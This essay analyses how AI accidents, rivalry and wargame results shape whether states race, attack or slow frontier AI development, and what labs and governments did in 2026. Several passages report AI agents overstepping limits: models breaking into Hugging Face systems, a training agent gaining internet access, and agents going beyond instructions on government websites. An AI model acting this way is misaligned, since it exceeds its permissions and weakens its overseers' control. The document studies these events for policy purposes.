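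According to Burdette and Demelash, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that human-level AI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that whoever develops it first will keep the advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight. A fast takeoff comes close to their most dangerous case if leaders recognise that it is happening.

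Burdette and Demelash nevertheless think that war is unlikely overall, a judgement they base on analysing three scenarios for preventive action, not on measured frequencies. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on followers threatening leaders. It also weakens the hope that attacks would slow the frontier, because a leader that bombs its closest follower removes competition and keeps its own projects intact.

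Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, has discussed attacks of this kind. He thinks that if China made a surprise breakthrough that brought it to human-level AI or close to it, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres before the work was complete. The United States would then be a state used to leading that was trying to avoid falling behind, so this case doesn't fit neatly into either of Burdette and Demelash's categories.

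To reduce the risk, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no attack on a few sites could stop a project. These measures would make attacks less effective, but they wouldn't change what leaders believe about AI.

Discussing the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks whether it is wise to persuade leaders that AI will transform the world if leaders who believe this are more likely to attack. The RAND prisoner's dilemma suggests that the answer depends partly on what else leaders come to believe. Leaders who learn only that AI is powerful will raise their estimate of *A*, which makes both racing and preventive war more attractive. If they also learn that a race could end in disaster for the winner, they will raise their estimate of *c* as well, and restraint becomes possible.

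### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Exercises put people, though rarely real leaders, in the position that these models describe. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players represent the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Three people who had run the game summarized what they saw in 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024.

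In these sessions, players in second place often attacked the leader. Players also disrupted each other's chip supplies. This slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the rivalry less stable. Players reached international agreements in some games but struggled to maintain them. Abecassis saw something similar in the smaller number of sessions described earlier.

The chip disruptions slowed the pace, as people who expect shocks to be self-limiting predict, but they also made further conflict more likely, as their critics predict. In the earlier illustration, this is a *p* below 1 and an *r* above 1. The sessions can't show whether the total danger rose, because nobody ran the same games without the disruptions.

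The game's designers wrote the rules for how much a chip shortage slows research, so the finding that progress slowed but didn't stop is partly their assumption. The players' reactions are better evidence, because the rules didn't determine them.

Players in second place attacked, whereas Burdette and Demelash expect the leader to be the more likely attacker. The difference may come from the kind of attack. Burdette and Demelash write about war, which a weaker state has strong reasons to avoid. In a game, a player in second place can try a smaller attack and face no real retaliation if it goes badly.

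### Two Moonshots and RAND's other exercises

RAND has built a larger programme of exercises about crises on the way to human-level AI. By the time Rich Girven described it, teams had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Each session lasts two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per session. Girven says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

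The players act as senior officials on the US National Security Council who have to recommend a response to the president. In one scenario, which RAND calls Robot Insurgency and ran four times, they face a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The attack resembles the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on, but unlike in the models, the state doesn't know whom to punish.

The Two Moonshots scenario is more directly about racing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions. Players began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company believed it had already reached that level and wanted direct government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion.

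Players who believed that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

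The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took human-level AI to mean. Many wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, since both events in the scenario were based on claims they couldn't verify. This suggests that the immediate response to a shock may depend on how a few advisers interpret uncertain reports, before anyone has established what the rival can do.

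The scenario involved no attack, but the news alone led players to discuss more investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. This supports the view that a frightened government would become more involved in AI development, although the measures discussed fall well short of a secret state project. It also suggests that some of this involvement would happen without an attack.

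### How far games can be trusted

Modelers choose the payoffs, so the results of Root and of Abraham and colleagues show what would follow if leaders valued the outcomes in a certain way, but not how leaders actually value them. In the example above, raising *c* from 10 to 30 turned a race that neither country could avoid into one that both could. Nobody has a good estimate of *c*, and *A* is nearly as uncertain.

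The exercises avoid this problem to some extent, because players bring their own values, but they aren't heads of government. They don't answer to voters or a politburo, and they have two hours instead of weeks. They face no real consequences for starting a war, which could make them bolder than real leaders. Others might be more willing to compromise, since nobody will accuse them of weakness afterwards.

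In Two Moonshots, everybody played on the American side and the organisers decided what China did, so it can show what Americans might advise after alarming news but not whether China would respond the same way. The link between players' beliefs and their advice is also ambiguous. Some players may have recommended aggressive measures because they believed in a lasting advantage, while others may have distrusted China from the start and used the idea of a lasting advantage to justify what they already wanted to do.

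*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis exercise, on a subject other than AI, that Swaine helped to organise for American and Chinese teams. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An exercise with participants from only one country can miss this kind of misreading. In the RAND model, restraint depends on *t*, each side's confidence that the other is holding back. If Swaine's teams were typical, a government could slow its AI work after a shock without raising its rival's confidence, because the rival wouldn't recognise the slowdown as restraint.

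### Leaders' beliefs about winning and losing control

Despite these weaknesses, the main finding of both the models and the exercises is that leaders are more likely to race or attack if they think coming first is decisive, and more likely to slow down if they fear losing control of AI. A shock pushes governments towards racing or attacking, or towards slowing down, depending on which belief it strengthens. Frelinger and Mueller also think the expectation of a first-mover advantage would be the main cause of an all-out race.

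Leaders don't all hold these beliefs now. According to IAPS, China's response will depend on whether its leaders think an American superintelligence would leave them powerless, and many influential people in China are sceptical. If the Chinese government stayed sceptical, it would have little reason to risk an attack, and might treat an accident or a cut in chip supplies as an ordinary economic problem. A visible American crash programme, or an American strike on a Chinese data centre, could well change its mind.

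Some American analysts doubt that the United States needs to protect its short lead in AI research. In October 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, several technology leaders were calling for companies to slow frontier research. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States could do this and keep its advantage, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for research while they go on selling AI. He thinks the country's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's and would take China years to match, whereas its research lead is only a few months. If officials accepted this, they would see less to gain from hurrying, and a shock would be less likely to make them race.

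The same advantage in compute makes China less likely to accept a joint slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will have to use threats as well as offers to get a deal. If an attack on American data centres destroyed half of American compute, the advantage would shrink from ninefold to 4.5-fold. China might then find it easier to accept a pause at existing levels, while American leaders would find it harder because they had lost much of the lead that made a pause tolerable.

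## Whether AI accidents slow development or tighten state control

In 2026, several AI systems did damage that no rival government had ordered. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal security test. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI event that could change policy. People who use the term usually hope such an event will make developers and governments more careful.

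### What a government might learn from an accident

An accident gives officials direct evidence of a danger they had known only from forecasts, without giving them anyone to retaliate against. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, for example, an accident could increase the harm leaders expect from a catastrophe without lowering their confidence in the rival. Developers in other countries train their models in similar ways, so they have reason to think they could have the same accident. If they respond by fixing the weakness, each later step of progress becomes less dangerous, which changes *r* in the way required for damping.

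The same accident could instead speed up development. If a government expects its rival to carry on, it may fear a careless rival even more and hurry to finish first. It could also decide that private companies can't be trusted with such systems and put its security agencies in charge of them. Those agencies would have reason to hide later accidents, because foreign governments could learn something from each one about what the country's AI can do. Other developers would then learn less from those accidents.

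Leaders could also do nothing. If several accidents do little harm, people may conclude that accidents are tolerable and stop worrying before a serious one happens.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that those rules required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that no leading laboratory had slowed down because of its own model's abilities before.

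Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models meant for release, and the company cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra as its reasons. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it gave no start date. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

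The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which an AI agent in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presented the pause as a response to growing reports of rogue agents. Public pressure may have played some part, but the pause began five days before OpenAI announced it.

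On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its Claude models entered outside systems during security tests, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

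OpenAI changed its procedures as well as its schedule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, describes frontier training with no live internet connection. The company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

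OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is working towards a full safety case, like those in aviation. These changes are the best evidence from 2026 for the warning-shot argument, because they could make later progress safer even after training returns to full speed. But OpenAI designed the changes and mostly judges them itself, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they improve safety.

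### How much time OpenAI lost

The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or roughly 5% of an 18-month takeoff. The actual loss could be larger, because OpenAI chose to begin a new training run with more safety training instead of restarting the one involved in the September incident, and so gave up whatever the old run had achieved. It could also be smaller, because the August pause covered only one stage of training and OpenAI went on with smaller runs. Its public products kept running throughout both pauses, so it still earned income from them.

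Release dates give a rough measure of the delay. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra on 7 August and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that parts of the model's development and release were delayed by several weeks. By the launch, the company had concluded that the model had critical cyber capabilities, but it released the model because it thought the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited less than two months longer than planned for a better model.

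The frontier as a whole barely slowed. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Nobody knows how good the November models would have been without the pauses, so the comparison can't rule out a delay of some weeks, but it does rule out anything like the long delays that would matter in a takeoff lasting several years.

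OpenAI's extra monitoring may slow its research more in the long run than its pauses did. In August it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watched. If that applied to all of a laboratory's research compute, the laboratory would have about 17% less for research. Its research pace would then be 9% lower if pace varies with the square root of compute, or 13% lower if pace varies with compute to the power of 0.78, as the AI Futures simulations imply. Over an 18-month takeoff, it would lose between 1.6 and 2.4 months of progress. This is a high estimate, because much of a laboratory's compute is used for work that needs less monitoring, and monitoring may use less compute as the methods improve.

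A developer that pays these costs alone also falls behind its competitors. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described OpenAI as wanting someone else to slow every developer down. At a staff meeting that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be hard to reach.

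By 30 November OpenAI was proposing shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that careful laboratories needed shared rules to avoid being left behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

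The accidents made OpenAI more willing to slow down but gave it no way to make other developers do the same. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, acknowledges that governments see the most capable AI as vital to their security. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI said it would press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Until governments adopt such standards, a company that pauses after an accident gives its rivals time to catch up or pull further ahead.

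### How governments responded

President Donald Trump showed little sign of learning the same lesson as OpenAI. In September, the same week OpenAI announced its second pause, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that their countries would share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But according to Condon, Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that its lead over China was large and would stay that way.

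This resembles the lesson that the right response to danger is to stay ahead, but Trump held that view before the September incidents. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The accidents therefore can't have caused his enthusiasm for the race, and they didn't change his mind about it. The agreement with Xi is weak evidence in the other direction, because the two governments were willing to discuss accidents while competing.

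On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees advanced AI at least partly as a matter of national security, as the amplifying view predicts. But private companies still own the laboratories and decide what to train, so the task force falls far short of a state project.

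Trump then became somewhat more open to safety rules without accepting a slowdown. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

State governments have moved towards requiring more openness from AI developers. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent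 audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws would help outsiders learn from accidents, but the accidents of 2026 probably didn't produce them. California's was already in force in January. Illinois's governor signed its law in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident, and legislatures rarely write and pass a law within a few weeks. The laws may still affect how the country responds to a worse accident, because a three-day reporting deadline makes it hard for a company or a government to keep an incident quiet.

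Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The Sanders-Casar bill hasn't become law, but if it did, it would both slow development and tighten state control, so state control need not mean a race.

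### The request to pause cryptography research

The strongest sign of secrecy came from a discovery, not an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep communications and records secure, and told the government about them. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American code-breaking and protects government communications, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to a summary on the news site Digg.

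On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

An intelligence agency reportedly tried to direct private research in one field, and the companies kept the results from most people, though they did less than the agency had asked. This looks more like the amplifying view's prediction than anything that followed the accidents. But restricting access to a dangerous finding can also be ordinary caution, since security researchers often keep a flaw quiet until the people affected have had time to fix it.

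The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because such discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. A foreign government that found the same weaknesses could use them while American researchers waited. The NSA's request could therefore slow American research without making anyone safer, unless the small team used the time to strengthen the codes.

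### What the responses have in common

| Response in 2026 | Slower | More secret | More state-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Yes, for about 25 days | No, the company disclosed them | No |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, by less than two months | No | No |
| OpenAI's new training rules | Probably slightly | No | No |
| American agreement with China to share information | No | Less secret, if they keep it | Slightly |
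| Super Intelligence Force | No sign of it | Unclear | Yes |
| State laws on safety reporting | Probably very little | No, more open | More regulated, but not directed |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Yes, if it passed | No | Yes |
| NSA request on cryptography | Yes, in one field | Yes | Yes |
| Companies' joint statement | No pause | Yes, for these findings | Partly |

No response so far has slowed frontier AI development for long, and nearly all the slowing has come from companies. The federal government has moved towards directing AI more, without trying to slow it as a whole. Secrecy has increased in one field whose findings had obvious value to spies. No response clearly fits the prediction of a secret, accelerated state project.

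The shocks in the table were too small to show how governments would respond to a serious accident. In the government website incidents, Condon reports that OpenAI's agents didn't appear to disclose any non-public information. A president can dismiss an incident like that, but couldn't dismiss one in which an AI system shut down hospitals or killed people. Responses may also take years to develop. A few months after the Osirak strike in 1981, hardly anyone outside Iraq could have known how large its hidden programme would become. One year of minor incidents at one country's companies can't settle whether accidents slow a takeoff.

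### Accidents as a cost of competing

Brian Jackson of RAND argues that safety can also be an advantage in the AI race, while the responses above treat it as something that makes a developer fall behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to keep happening indefinitely as AI agents enter already complicated systems. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts are complex and closely linked, however good the safety devices are.

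If Jackson is right, reaching advanced AI first matters less than what a country gains from it over time, minus the damage from accidents. He gives the example of a runner-up that starts later but eventually overtakes the winner because its accident costs are 5% lower.

How long a follower takes to overtake the leader depends heavily on how costly accidents are. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries, and accidents cost the leader 90 a year. If accidents cost the follower 5% less, it loses 85.5 a year. The leader then keeps 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so a follower that starts a year late overtakes the leader's cumulative total about 3.2 years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, the leader keeps 80 a year and the follower 81, and overtaking takes 81 years.

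The incidents Jackson had seen by July were closer to the low-cost case. Most had modest costs, which fell mainly on the people and organisations responsible, so they gave governments little competitive reason to slow down. Worse accidents would strengthen that reason, but a takeoff may not leave enough time for it to matter. Even with costs of 90 a year, a follower six months behind would need about 19 months to overtake the leader.

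Leaders who accepted Jackson's argument would still have less reason to panic about coming second, a fear that is a major cause of racing and preventive attacks. Few leaders seem to accept the argument. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage, although both include some measures to manage that risk.

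Accidents can also change who leads. A follower can learn from the leader's mistakes without suffering the damage, so an accident confined to the leading company or country narrows the gap. An accident that spreads through shared software or supply chains hits everyone, including countries that gain little from AI. Countries that had prepared would then lose least, whether or not they were ahead. Like a strike on both sides' data centres, a shared accident could slow everyone without making either side fear the other more, but only if each side believed the other hadn't caused it.

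### When the government backs the developer

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members responding to a serious AI incident. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

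The officials found it hard to act against the company because they would have had to admit that the government had failed to oversee it, and accept the political and economic damage of punishing a national asset. They also could not reliably assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

A government that ran AI development would have more power to stop it after an accident but less reason to admit that it should, because it would be judging its own work and delaying its own programme. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that state control would make development more careful. When OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026, by contrast, the company bore the burden of pausing, and officials could criticise it freely.

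In the second part of the exercise, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safety limits, which anyone could download and run. The government's influence over the first company no longer helped much, because criminals could switch to the new model. A country that restrains its own developers after an accident faces the same difficulty if foreign developers carry on.

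The officials also spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. OpenAI's response to Astra somewhat supports this. The company had already written down what it would do if a model might be too capable, and it slowed down before Astra had harmed anyone. Governments also need to prepare ways of working together, because international talks in the exercises moved too slowly to help.

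Participants did think a crisis could bring attention, money and political will, as proponents of the warning-shot argument expect. But they talked about using these for lasting preparedness, such as better defences for critical infrastructure, which would reduce the damage from later accidents without necessarily slowing AI. The participants were officials from countries that don't lead the AI race. American or Chinese leaders would have more to lose by restraining a developer they had backed, and would probably find it even harder.
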